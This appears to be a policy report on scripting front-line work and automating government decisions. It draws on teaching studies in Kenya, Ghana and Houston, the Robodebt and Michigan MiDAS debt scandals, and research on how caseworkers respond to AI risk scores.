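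The researchers found little support for some common objections to scripts. The weakest pupils gained the most. In primary grades, gains were about as large when the researchers left out questions that pupils could answer from memory. Bridge pupils did neither better nor worse than others on a creativity test in which they thought of uses for a spoon. Pupils and parents were also more likely to say that Bridge teachers gave children work suited to their individual needs.

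The most important result for anyone thinking of scripting other kinds of work is that Bridge's pupils gained even when their teachers were new. Only 23 per cent of its primary teachers had a teaching certificate when the company hired them, and new recruits got ten days of training. Pupils whose teachers had been at Bridge for less than two years still gained 0.73 of a school year more than they would have elsewhere, compared with 0.89 for all primary pupils. Gray-Lobe and colleagues could not detect a difference in pupils' gains according to teachers' experience or teachers' own school exam results. A detailed script may therefore make up for a good deal of missing skill. But nearly all the teachers were young and lightly trained, so the comparison is little help in predicting what a script would do for a skilled teacher.

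However, the lottery measured the effect of attending a Bridge school, and those schools differed from others in much more than their lesson guides. Head teachers also had scripts for supervising staff. Each day they looked in on every teacher twice and watched one full lesson. Tablets recorded when each lesson began and ended. The company controlled hiring and firing, and dismissed a sizeable number of teachers. Primary classes had 20 pupils on average, against 34 in public schools, and the primary school day was 35 minutes longer.

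The researchers estimated that class size accounted for less than a fifth of the effect. A longer school day can't fully explain it either, because pupils in the upper primary grades still gained at least half a year of schooling even though their day at Bridge was no longer than elsewhere. But the researchers had no group of schools with only the scripts or only the supervision, so an agency that bought the scripts alone can't count on the same result.

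Some teachers also departed from the guides. In a survey by two teachers' organisations that opposed Bridge, 52 per cent of its teachers said they always followed the guides, while a third said they did so only "from time to time". If those answers are right, the schools got their results with teachers using a good deal of discretion they had not officially been given.

Several of the evaluation's funders had links to Bridge's investors, including the World Bank, whose investment arm had put money into the company. The researchers report receiving no payment from Bridge. Critics objected to the company's low pay and long hours, and filed complaints about pupils' safety. Bridge later closed 293 of its 405 Kenyan schools. Its parent company now mainly sells its methods to governments, whose teachers use them while employed on ordinary public-sector terms.

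### Longer scripts and the changes teachers make

The Bridge study compared scripted schools with ordinary ones, so it could not show whether a shorter script would have worked as well. RTI International, a non-profit that runs reading programmes for aid agencies, examined this in 2017 by comparing 34 teachers' guides from 19 of its projects in 13 countries. Because RTI was studying its own programmes, it had an interest in showing that guides in general worked, but less reason to find that some of its guides were too long.

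The researchers gave each guide a score for how heavily it was scripted:

score = 50 × (pages per lesson ÷ the highest in the group) + 50 × (words per page ÷ the highest in the group)

A guide with half as many pages as the longest guide and half as many words per page as the densest would score 50. Actual scores ranged from about 20, for an Indonesian guide, to 82, for a French guide used in Haiti. Lessons in the French guide averaged 3,679 words, and teachers had an hour for each.

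Projects with guides raised children's reading speed by an average of 6.1 correct words a minute. Gains were smaller where scripting was heavier, falling by 1.4 words a minute for every ten points on the scale, although the relationship was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Scripting scores explained only 12 per cent of the differences between projects. RTI's newer projects also tended to have shorter guides, and their staff had learned from earlier mistakes, so the shorter scripts may not have caused the larger gains. In Kenya, for example, an early project used English lessons of about 1,500 words, and its more successful national successor cut them to about 300.

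Another weakness of the score is that it measures length. A short lesson can fix every word a teacher says, and a long one may be full of explanations that help a teacher adapt. The finding therefore supports cutting words that teachers have no time to read, but it is weaker evidence for giving teachers more freedom.

RTI's researchers also watched 27 lessons in Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and Uganda and recorded every change teachers made to the plan. They judged that 59 per cent of the changes made the lesson worse, 26 per cent improved it and the rest made no difference. This seriously challenges the assumption that workers know best, especially since the researchers had picked schools that were carrying out the programme well.

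When teachers skipped part of a scripted activity, the observers nearly always thought it harmful, often because the teachers had dropped the part in which children practised by themselves. Of the additions teachers made, 43 per cent helped and about a third did harm. One teacher in Malawi brought a bicycle into class to explain a new word. A teacher in Ethiopia added four words to an exercise, and the children struggled to copy them. A designer could conclude that a script should guard against workers skipping essential steps but give them more freedom to add to it.

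In Uganda 74 per cent of changes made lessons worse, compared with 24 per cent in Kenya. Some of the Ugandan teachers' trouble came from the guide, which printed the instructions in one place and the content in others, so teachers had to leaf back and forth during the lesson. A quarter of those interviewed said they had forgotten an activity. The remedy for such lapses is a better layout, though they look like poor judgment in the statistics.

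These percentages record the observers' opinions. Nobody tested the children to see whether a particular change helped or harmed them, and the observers worked for the organisation whose lesson plans they used as the standard. A teacher who replaced group work with whole-class practice for a good reason might still have received a bad mark.

RTI advised its projects to fully script the first lessons in a guide, then shorten the instructions once teachers knew the routine. One Kenyan teacher similarly recommended that newcomers get used to the full script before moving on to the short one.

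### Lessons drafted with generative AI in Ghana

*How to Build a Reader* (Andersen, Graffy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Ghana of a programme that lies between a script and a structured guide. The programme comes from the non-profit Inspiring Teachers, and its designers use generative AI. The researchers randomly assigned 80 low-fee private schools either to use it in first grade or to carry on as before. After nine months, children in the programme schools scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on a standard reading test. The gain was 0.76 standard deviations for matching letters to sounds and 0.25 for reading comprehension, though the comprehension gain could have been due to chance.

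The guide gives teachers a partly scripted lesson for each of the first four days of the week. On the fifth day, the teacher gives a short test and goes back over whatever the children have not understood. Once a term, as Andersen and colleagues describe, the teacher also listens to each child read for a minute, and a phone app calculates the child's reading speed and shows who is falling behind. The designers set most of the lesson but reserve time for the teacher to find out what particular children need.

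The lesson designers use the AI, and teachers never deal with it directly. A language model can write, in moments, a story that fits the week's theme and existing characters and uses only words the children know, plus one new word. The designers then judge whether the story is any good. They also use AI to illustrate the stories and to draft versions of lessons for other countries. This way, an expert has time to check a lesson before any child sees it.

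The trial can't show whether AI made the lessons better or worse, because no group of schools used guides written without it. A pilot in Uganda, where the designers adapted the lessons with AI, found a similar advantage of 0.51 standard deviations over nearby schools, but the schools were not randomly assigned. Graffy also heads Inspiring Teachers, though outside examiners gave the Ghanaian tests and he did not see the questions beforehand.

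Newer teachers seemed to benefit most. The researchers used a statistical model to predict which children would gain the most from the programme. In the quarter of children with the largest predicted gains, teachers averaged four years' experience, compared with 13 in the quarter with the smallest. The two groups also differed in other ways, including the languages the children spoke, so experience may not be the reason. It is a plausible one, though, because a ready-made lesson saves a beginner more work than it saves a teacher who already has a good lesson.

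Among the programme schools, Andersen and colleagues found no clear link between how closely a school followed the programme and how well its pupils read. The estimate was imprecise, so following the programme closely may still matter. But the finding gives the organisation little reason to put much more effort into enforcing it.

### Houston's centrally written lessons

Houston has made tightly specified lessons part of a much larger reform, to which front-line staff have publicly objected. In June 2023 Texas took over the city's school district, replaced its elected board and appointed Mike Miles as superintendent. He introduced the New Education System, a model that now covers about 130 schools. Its main elements include scripted lesson plans, regular coaching and extra classroom staff, according to Templeton, Friedman and Heller's *Houston ISD Takeover* (2026). District-written lessons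 have spread well beyond those schools. According to Community Impact's *A tale of two districts* (2025), Miles expected all but five of the district's schools to use its curriculum in 2025–26.

Test results have risen sharply. In the reform schools, the share of Algebra I pupils meeting the state's standard for their grade rose from 20 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2026. Across the district, the number of schools with one of the two lowest state ratings fell from 120 to 13. These are largely the district's own figures, reported by the local television station KPRC 2 in *HISD STAAR scores show academic gains three years after state takeover*. A general improvement in Texas does not explain the gains, because in grades three to eight the share of Houston pupils meeting the maths standard rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across the tests, while the statewide share rose by only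 one.

Many teachers left during the same period. Templeton and colleagues found that 58.6 per cent of those teaching in 2023–24 were at the same school a year later, compared with an average of 74.8 per cent before the takeover. The number of first-year teachers rose by 65 per cent in two years. The share of teachers with no certificate rose from 1 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. Retention in Houston was already falling and the share of certified teachers was shrinking across Texas, but the change in Houston was abrupt. In Community Impact's *Heights* (2025), the president of the teachers' union said that many of those who had resigned named the structured lesson plans as a main reason.

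The most relevant complaint for a buyer of AI came from students, who said at a press conference covered by the Houston Press that teachers had to use AI-made lesson slides full of errors. Melissa Yarborough, a former reading teacher, said that administrators walking between classrooms wanted to hear the same thing from different teachers, and that the scripts left no room to help pupils who had special needs or were still learning English. These are accusations from opponents of the reform, and they don't show how many slides were wrong. If they are accurate, this is worse than the arrangement in Ghana, because the teachers were given faulty material and pressured not to depart from it.

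The students also accused the district of keeping pupils out of certain courses to improve its scores. The district says about 1,400 more eighth-graders now take Algebra I, which is hard to reconcile with that accusation, at least for algebra. Families view the district less negatively than the protests suggest. In a survey reported by K-12 Dive, an education news site, just over 90 per cent viewed it positively.

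All of these results are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't show whether the scripts, rather than other changes, caused the test results or the departures. The reform schools also had higher pay, more support staff and more money per pupil, according to *Checking in on HISD's status*, an Off the Kuff blog post quoting the Houston Chronicle. The district lost 7,381 pupils in 2024–25 alone, so the children who sat the later tests were not the same group. State takeovers don't usually raise scores, so they don't offer a simpler explanation. Education Week's *Houston’s Sweeping School Changes* (2023) describes a study of takeovers between 2011 and 2016 that found no consistent improvement over similar districts.

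Houston's scores and staffing may mean that good scripts helped less experienced teachers get better results, as they seem to have done in Kenya. They may instead mean that the scripts drove out experienced teachers who would have done better still. If the second explanation is even partly true, a tight script can make itself necessary, because it leaves the agency with workers who need one.

### How tight to make a script

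All this research judged scripts by what pupils learned or what observers thought of a lesson. None of the researchers put a mistake into a guide to see whether teachers would notice it. The usual measures of fidelity would even count correcting a mistake as a fault. RTI's observers, for example, scored a skipped activity as three changes whatever the teacher's reason, so a teacher who dropped an exercise because it was wrong would have received the same score as one who forgot it. The large gains in Kenya and Ghana therefore show that scripts can improve ordinary performance, but not how scripts affect front-line oversight.

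Central testing can find some faults in scripted lessons. Bridge tested pupils up to seven times a year in each subject and used the results to improve its guides. Such testing would probably reveal a lesson that confused everybody. It is less likely to reveal one that fails only a few unusual children, and it cannot reveal a false statement that also appears in the test.

For ordinary performance, the choice comes down to whether workers who are free to depart from a script would fix more cases than they spoil. Let w be the share of cases in which the script gives the wrong instruction, c the share of those cases that workers would put right, and f the share of the other cases that they would spoil by departing from a good instruction. If all errors are equally serious, freedom helps when

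w × c > (1 − w) × f.

The script's quality and the variety of cases both affect w. Even a well-written script will be wrong more often when cases differ in ways its designers did not foresee. Workers' skill affects c and f. The table uses invented figures, in which new workers fix 40 per cent of the script's errors and spoil 10 per cent of the remaining cases, while experienced workers fix 80 per cent and spoil 2 per cent.

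| Situation | Script wrong, per 100 cases | Workers fix | Workers spoil | Effect of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New workers, similar cases, tested script | 5 | 2 | 9.5 | 7.5 more errors |
| Experienced workers, similar cases, tested script | 5 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 fewer errors |
| New workers, similar cases, untested script | 20 | 8 | 8 | No change |
| New workers, varied cases | 30 | 12 | 7 | 5 fewer errors |
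| Experienced workers, varied cases | 30 | 24 | 1.4 | 22.6 fewer errors |

Work should be tightly scripted when workers are new, cases are alike and the script has worked in practice, and should move towards a structured guide as any of these stops being true. Bridge fits the first row fairly well, because its teachers were inexperienced and a lesson on counting to ten is much the same in every classroom. Most public agencies deal with more varied cases, so they should be careful about copying Bridge's degree of control in the hope of matching its results.

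In the fourth row, freedom helps, but 25 of every 100 cases still end badly. Besides loosening the script, an agency in that position should send the unusual cases to experienced colleagues, or find out which kinds of case the script gets wrong and rewrite it.

The row for untested scripts matters most for AI. A language model can write a separate script for each case, which could reduce the errors that come from forcing varied cases into one procedure. But each script is untested when the worker reads it out. Direct Instruction's designers revised their lessons after watching pupils use them, and Ghana's designers check each AI-written story. An agency that generates scripts during a conversation can't test or check them first. It should rely on the worker to judge the script only if the worker has the skill.

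An agency can estimate c and f by checking a sample of its logged departures to see which ones improved the decision. It should adjust the calculation when some errors are more serious than others. A nurse who skips an identity check may give someone the wrong drug, so that step should stay fixed even for experts. The agency should also loosen the script as workers gain experience. How fast to do so depends on how people learn, which has been examined in trials that compared following a script with adapting it.

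The rule leaves out reporting. If a teacher corrects a faulty lesson without reporting it, every other classroom keeps using it, much as the nurses who worked around missing supplies left the cause in place. Even the tightest script should let workers stop when an instruction looks wrong and tell the people who wrote it. Supervisors who measure fidelity should record these stops separately from forgotten steps.

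In the benefits office, a script for phone calls with claimants who have unexplained deposits could require the identity check, the legal warning and a question about loans. New caseworkers could read the whole script aloud for their first few months, and experienced ones could work from a list of the points to cover. Both could add their own questions. If they left out a required question, they would write down why, and whoever maintains the script would read those reasons every week.

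## Which cases can be closed without a caseworker

A worker reading from a script can stop when an instruction looks wrong, but nobody is there to stop a computer that closes a case by itself, so the agency has to be surer of the instruction beforehand. The Dutch tax authority settles about 10 million returns a year this way. Agencies in Australia and Michigan used similar automation and demanded money from more than 400,000 people on evidence that did not justify it.

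All of these systems ran on arithmetic and if/then rules, without needing modern AI, and the worst errors were in the agencies' instructions. A more capable system following the same instructions would have made the same errors.

### How Dutch agencies took officials out of routine decisions

Until the mid-1960s, Dutch officials decided each student's grant individually. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. If a student's parents were shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, the officials estimated the family's income. They could also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

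*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this office computerised. At first the computer only stored records and printed the officials' decisions. But printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, and those required the same information about every student. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. Later, students began entering their own data and the office became a system-level bureaucracy, in which the computer decides and the staff maintain it, answer questions and handle objections.

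Traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped someone for speeding could let the driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends out a fixed fine.

Both tasks suited automation because the law could be written as if/then rules. For example, if a car is 15 kilometres an hour over the limit, the fine is a set amount. Other laws only list the interests that an official must weigh, and programmers can't turn those into a decision tree without doing the weighing themselves. Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases and left out teaching, nursing and policing.

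The discretion in these agencies passed to the people who wrote the software, because they had to decide what each vague term in the law meant. In the student grants system, they interpreted the travel expense rules for every student in the country in a way that a court later rejected.

The automated rules were also rigid. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might once have got a lower fine, but the new law did not allow it. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances the software cannot take into account. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision trees so that anyone could check them.

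Some evidence suggests that partial automation is worse than either full automation or none. In Dutch research, Groothuis and Svensson found that decisions were legally much sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors arose where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. An agency that automates nine-tenths of a decision and leaves the rest to an official may therefore get less from the official than it expects.

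*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes two more Dutch systems. When a municipality registers a birth, the benefits agency prepares a claim for child benefit, which the parents check. In 2014 the computer decided 77 per cent of these claims. Officials handled the rest, either because the software had flagged them as possible fraud or because there was an international element, such as a birth abroad, and the records were incomplete. The tax authority's computer decided about 90 per cent of returns, most of them filled in with data the authority already held.

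The researchers thought these agencies had become fairer and more efficient in many respects, since an official's prejudices no longer affected who got a benefit. But they found new weaknesses. The tax authority's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it for their decisions, so one mistake can spread. Some systems could not delete a wrong entry and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. Even the agencies' technical staff could hardly trace the rules the software applied.

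Zouridis and colleagues cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that staff in such agencies still used judgment when interpreting cases, although managers could no longer see it. The software also determined which cases reached an official, so officials couldn't correct a difficult case that it had misclassified as easy.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to recover overpaid benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an official account of the inquiries that followed.

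An invented example is enough to explain its main error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing, and reports all of this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. Robodebt spread the total evenly:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

She declared no income while on benefits, so the system credits her with A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights.

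Her supposed debt is smaller than the A$13,000 of imaginary income, because benefits fall by only part of each dollar earned. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

Averaging gets the annual total right, but it subtracts A$1,000 from her earnings for each fortnight she worked and adds A$1,000 for each fortnight she didn't. She received no benefits while she was working, so she gains nothing from the first error, and the second puts her in debt. The method would have worked for somebody with the same pay every fortnight, but people on benefits often have earnings that start and stop, so the department was using it on the people for whom it worked worst.

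The answer would also have been right if the employer had given the exact dates of the job and the system had averaged over those 13 fortnights. But employers could give the whole financial year as the period of employment, and often did.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), described the old process. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to give details of its payments. The department might claim a debt only after that. In the invented example, a phone call or a letter to the employer would have settled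 the matter.

Under Robodebt, the annual tax figure became the main evidence, and the person had to disprove it. Disproving it could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for only six months. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to force people to respond online, and told compliance officers to send people to the website. Anyone who didn't reply could receive a debt based on averaging. People who replied could too, because the department asked them online to confirm their annual earnings without warning them how it would use the figure.

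In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Even so, from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of the people the online system had dealt with. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts.

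### What staff reported and what became of it

Front-line workers noticed the problem within months. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, collected the warnings the Royal Commission documented. Early in 2016, while the scheme was still run manually, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists".

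In February 2017 Taylor wrote to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, that the way compliance staff calculated debts had changed dramatically in 18 months. Campbell told the Royal Commission that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had referred them to the relevant part of the department, the Northern Daily Leader reported. She did not send them to the department's lawyers. A few weeks earlier, a message to staff had denied any change in how the department assessed income, and the Commission found that Campbell knew the denial was false. In 2024 an official inquiry found that she had committed 12 breaches, including failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints (The New Daily, 2024).

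Karen Harfield, a more senior manager who had taken over the rollout, suggested in January 2017 that the department declare a major incident and re-examine the scheme's assumptions. In evidence quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), she said her superior angrily dismissed the idea and expected her to do as she was told.

The checks outside the department also failed. Some people appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in 2017 that the system's rules met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that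 another had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for Cabinet.

Keeping caseworkers would not have been enough to stop Robodebt. Taylor was a caseworker who understood the error and reported it to the right people. A worker free to act on what she knew could at least have protected the people whose files she handled.

### The legal fault and the automation fault

Robodebt was unlawful because it averaged annual income across fortnights, while Australian law based each benefit payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. Government lawyers had raised this concern in 2014, before the scheme began. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The legal problem would have been the same if officials had done the calculation by hand. Officials in the scheme's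 first version also relied on the annual tax figure when a person didn't respond.

The automation was at fault because it removed the investigation that would have exposed false debts, while sending out notices about 50 times as fast as the old process had reviewed files. The software also had ordinary defects, sometimes deleting income that people had declared and counting earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

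The two faults need different remedies. If Parliament had legalised averaging, the woman in the example would have owed A$5,850 for fortnights in which she had no income, and no court could have helped her. If the system had received her actual pay for each fortnight, it would have found no discrepancy and could have closed her case correctly without a caseworker. A caseworker would also have reached the right answer, but only with the old powers rather than instructions to average.

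The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also told the agency that now runs benefits to consult front-line staff when designing programmes and to respond to what they report. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

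### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan provides a rare comparison between decisions a computer made alone and decisions in which staff took part. In October 2013 the state's unemployment insurance agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system searched claimants' records for discrepancies, sent a questionnaire when it found one, and then used a logic tree to decide whether the person had committed fraud. It could also collect the money by taking tax refunds and part of a person's wages. Failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to a later appeal judgment published by FindLaw.

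The agency stopped making these findings automatically in August 2015 and then reviewed its old cases. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Among 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, reviewers reversed 85 per cent. Among 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, they reversed 44 per cent. (A frequently quoted error rate of 93 per cent, reported by the Associated Press (2017), comes from an earlier stage of the review that covered 22,427 cases.)

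The agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer to investigators, who may have received cases in which fraud was more likely. We therefore can't conclude that adding an investigator halved the errors. A process in which 44 per cent of fraud accusations are wrong is also unacceptable, whether or not staff are involved.

The reasons appear in an interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then reviewers had examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then claimed unemployment benefit for the other nine would appear to have earned $400 in each of the 13 weeks. This is Robodebt's error over a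 shorter period. Averaging was the agency's method until the federal Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who applied the method carefully would still reach the wrong answer.

A diligent investigator could have prevented other reversals. In 15 per cent, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in 5 per cent there had been no overpayment. Without averaging, the reversal rate for these cases would have been between 13 and 20 per cent, depending on whether the averaged cases would have held up on other evidence or never arisen. Changing the rule would have prevented more wrong findings than investigators could have prevented by taking more care.

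A deeper problem with automating this decision was that fraud depends on intent, which a discrepancy between two records can't show. In most of the reversals across the whole review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS used the questionnaire to judge intent, and treated a failure to respond as an answer.

The reversals are an imperfect measure of error. Reviewers reversed the averaged cases unless the employer could supply weekly wages, which many employers were reluctant to do, so they probably reversed some cases against guilty people. They also examined only people the agency had accused, so the reversals don't show how much fraud the system missed.

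Appeals had corrected little of this. The agency resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total, and the other 62,784 stood until the review. An agency that treats few appeals as proof of accuracy would have judged MiDAS accurate.

Officials' involvement also did not prevent harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded back a whole year's allowance because of a small mistake. A risk model selected some applications for officials to check, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why the model had chosen a family. They also applied a harsh all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

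Michigan now uses AI to process applications for food aid, and Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes worries about a repeat of MiDAS. In the article, Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, notes that real fraud is rare, so developers have little good data for building a tool to detect it. When fraud is rare, even an accurate tool can produce mostly false flags. If 1 per cent of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and the tool correctly classifies 95 per cent of both honest and fraudulent claims, it catches 95 of the 100 fraudulent claims but also flags 495 honest ones. That makes 84 per cent of its flags wrong. Such flags can help an investigator decide where to look, but an agency can't treat them as findings.

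### Conditions for closing a case automatically

An agency should close a case without a caseworker only when the rules are complete, the data are reliable, errors are reversible, the outcome favours the person, and someone has the power to reopen the case. The Dutch child benefit system comes close to meeting these conditions for routine claims, while Robodebt and MiDAS met none of them.

Rules are complete when they settle every case the system will decide, including the exceptions. A lawyer should approve the programmers' reading of each vague term. If the agency's log shows that workers often departed from the rules for good reasons the rules don't mention, the rules are incomplete.

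Accurate data can still be unreliable for a particular decision. Annual earnings are the right figure for an annual tax bill, so the Dutch tax authority can fill in a return and ask the taxpayer to confirm it. Australia also used annual earnings, but to work out benefits that depended on income in each fortnight. A designer should therefore compare what each field measures, and over what period, with what the law requires. A failure to reply should never count as data, because the person may have moved house or not understood the letter.

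Reversing an error means more than refunding the money. A late refund does not restore a home that someone lost because her benefits stopped. The correction also has to reach every other agency that copied the wrong figure, and the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied sometimes made this difficult. Before launch, the agency should enter a false decision about a test claimant, correct it, and check whether the correction reaches all the other agencies that received the false decision.

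If automatic decisions are limited to favourable outcomes, the system can grant a claim but must send a possible refusal, penalty or debt to a caseworker. Mistaken grants still cost money, and they can hurt claimants if the agency later demands repayment, but a person who wrongly gets a benefit can at least pay the rent in the meantime. A reasonable objection is that this condition would rule out automatic speeding fines, which most people accept. Those fines are tolerable because a camera records the offence directly and the penalty is fixed and fairly small. An agency could relax the condition for similar decisions if it meets the remaining conditions unusually well. It should not do so for fraud, because fraud depends on intent, which can't be recorded directly.

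The person who can reopen a case needs access to the original records and the authority to change the result, even if the law gives claimants no right to human review. Claimants need that person's phone number. The same person should report repeated errors to whoever maintains the rules. Australia's tribunal could correct individual debts, but the department ignored the tribunal's reasons, so the system kept producing incorrect ones.

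Language models can widen the range of cases that meet these conditions. A current model can read a lender's letter or ask a claimant about a deposit, so it may obtain facts that a form would miss. However, the agency can't inspect a language model's reasoning as it would a published decision tree, so it has to test the model on many past cases instead. A model told to average annual income might object, as Taylor did, but the objection would help only if the agency had arranged for someone to read it. The safest use is to let the model close the claims it can grant and pass the others to a caseworker with the evidence it has collected.

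### Two decisions in the benefits office

Suppose that in the invented benefits office, employers report pay every week and the rules define exactly which income counts. The system could use payroll records to make two very different decisions automatically. It could grant a claim when the records put the claimant's income below the limit, or demand repayment with a fraud penalty when they disagree with what the claimant declared.

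| Condition | Granting a claim below the limit | Demanding repayment and a fraud penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | Yes, the system adds up income and compares it with the limit | No, someone must judge whether the claimant meant to deceive |
| Reliable data | Yes, if the claimant has only ordinary wages | No, payroll records can't explain why two figures differ |
| Reversible errors | Mostly, the office can stop future payments and absorb the loss | Often not, since the claimant may miss rent while paying |
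| Favourable outcome | Yes | No |
| A person who can reopen it | A caseworker can correct the amount | A caseworker can cancel the debt, but only if the claimant dares to object |

The office should automate the grants and leave the fraud decisions to caseworkers. The system can still help with fraud cases by finding discrepancies, as Australia's did before Robodebt, as long as a caseworker contacts the claimant before anyone alleges a debt. The woman whose sister lent her money would not get an automatic grant, because the deposit appears to put her over the limit. Her claim would go to a caseworker, who could phone her.

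If 240 of the office's 600 weekly claims qualify for automatic grants, its 10 caseworkers can spend an average of 50 minutes on each of the other 360, up from 30. This assumes that the office keeps all its caseworkers and doesn't take on more claims. The remaining claims will also be harder on average than the original 600, so they will need some of the extra time.

The office can't rely on claimants to report mistaken grants, so a caseworker should check a random 12 of the 240 grants each week. At half an hour each, this takes six of the team's 300 weekly hours. If all 300 grants checked over 25 weeks are correct, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. If a grant was wrong because of a faulty rule, the office can find every other claim the rule decided and correct them together, which would be much harder if the error had come from one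 caseworker's habits.

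## When and in what form AI help should reach the worker

With the routine grants automated, caseworkers in the benefits office still decide 360 claims a week, and AI could help them in four ways. It could give them a score or recommendation, so that they judge only whether to accept it. It could summarise the file, which leaves them the decision but determines which facts they read first. It could draft the whole decision, including the letter, for them to edit. Or it could point out possible mistakes after they have decided. The same model could do all four, but caseworkers can catch different mistakes with each.

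### Scores and recommendations

Three Dutch experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no sign of automation bias, the excessive trust in computers that scores are often feared to encourage. Participants made a decision about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed that an algorithm had made the prediction followed it no more often than those who believed that a human expert had. This was true of both the 1,509 people in the first two experiments and the 1,345 civil servants in the third.

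The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. It was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's. The civil servants did not show it, perhaps because the experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch officials wary of discrimination, a caution that may not last.

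*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They similarly trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Such officers might correct a faulty system's recommendations, but even a fair system would do little to reduce their own biases.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of maltreatment to investigate, spending about 12 minutes on each. A team first read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached an initial view. Some teams, chosen at random, then opened a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within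 two years.

When a score agreed with the teams, they took it as confirmation and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for example by saying it gave too much weight to old events. The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed. In one, the team saw a score of 16 and looked again at some cuts that nobody had been able to explain. In the other, a 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child.

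The teams were partly right to be sceptical. The score used no information from the new report, so a team that had just read about an injury knew something important that the score left out. But some caseworkers also wrongly assumed that the score reflected parents' criminal records. And the researchers saw nobody question a score that agreed with the team, although it had the same gaps. The researchers didn't track what happened to the children, so they couldn't determine whether the teams should have changed more decisions.

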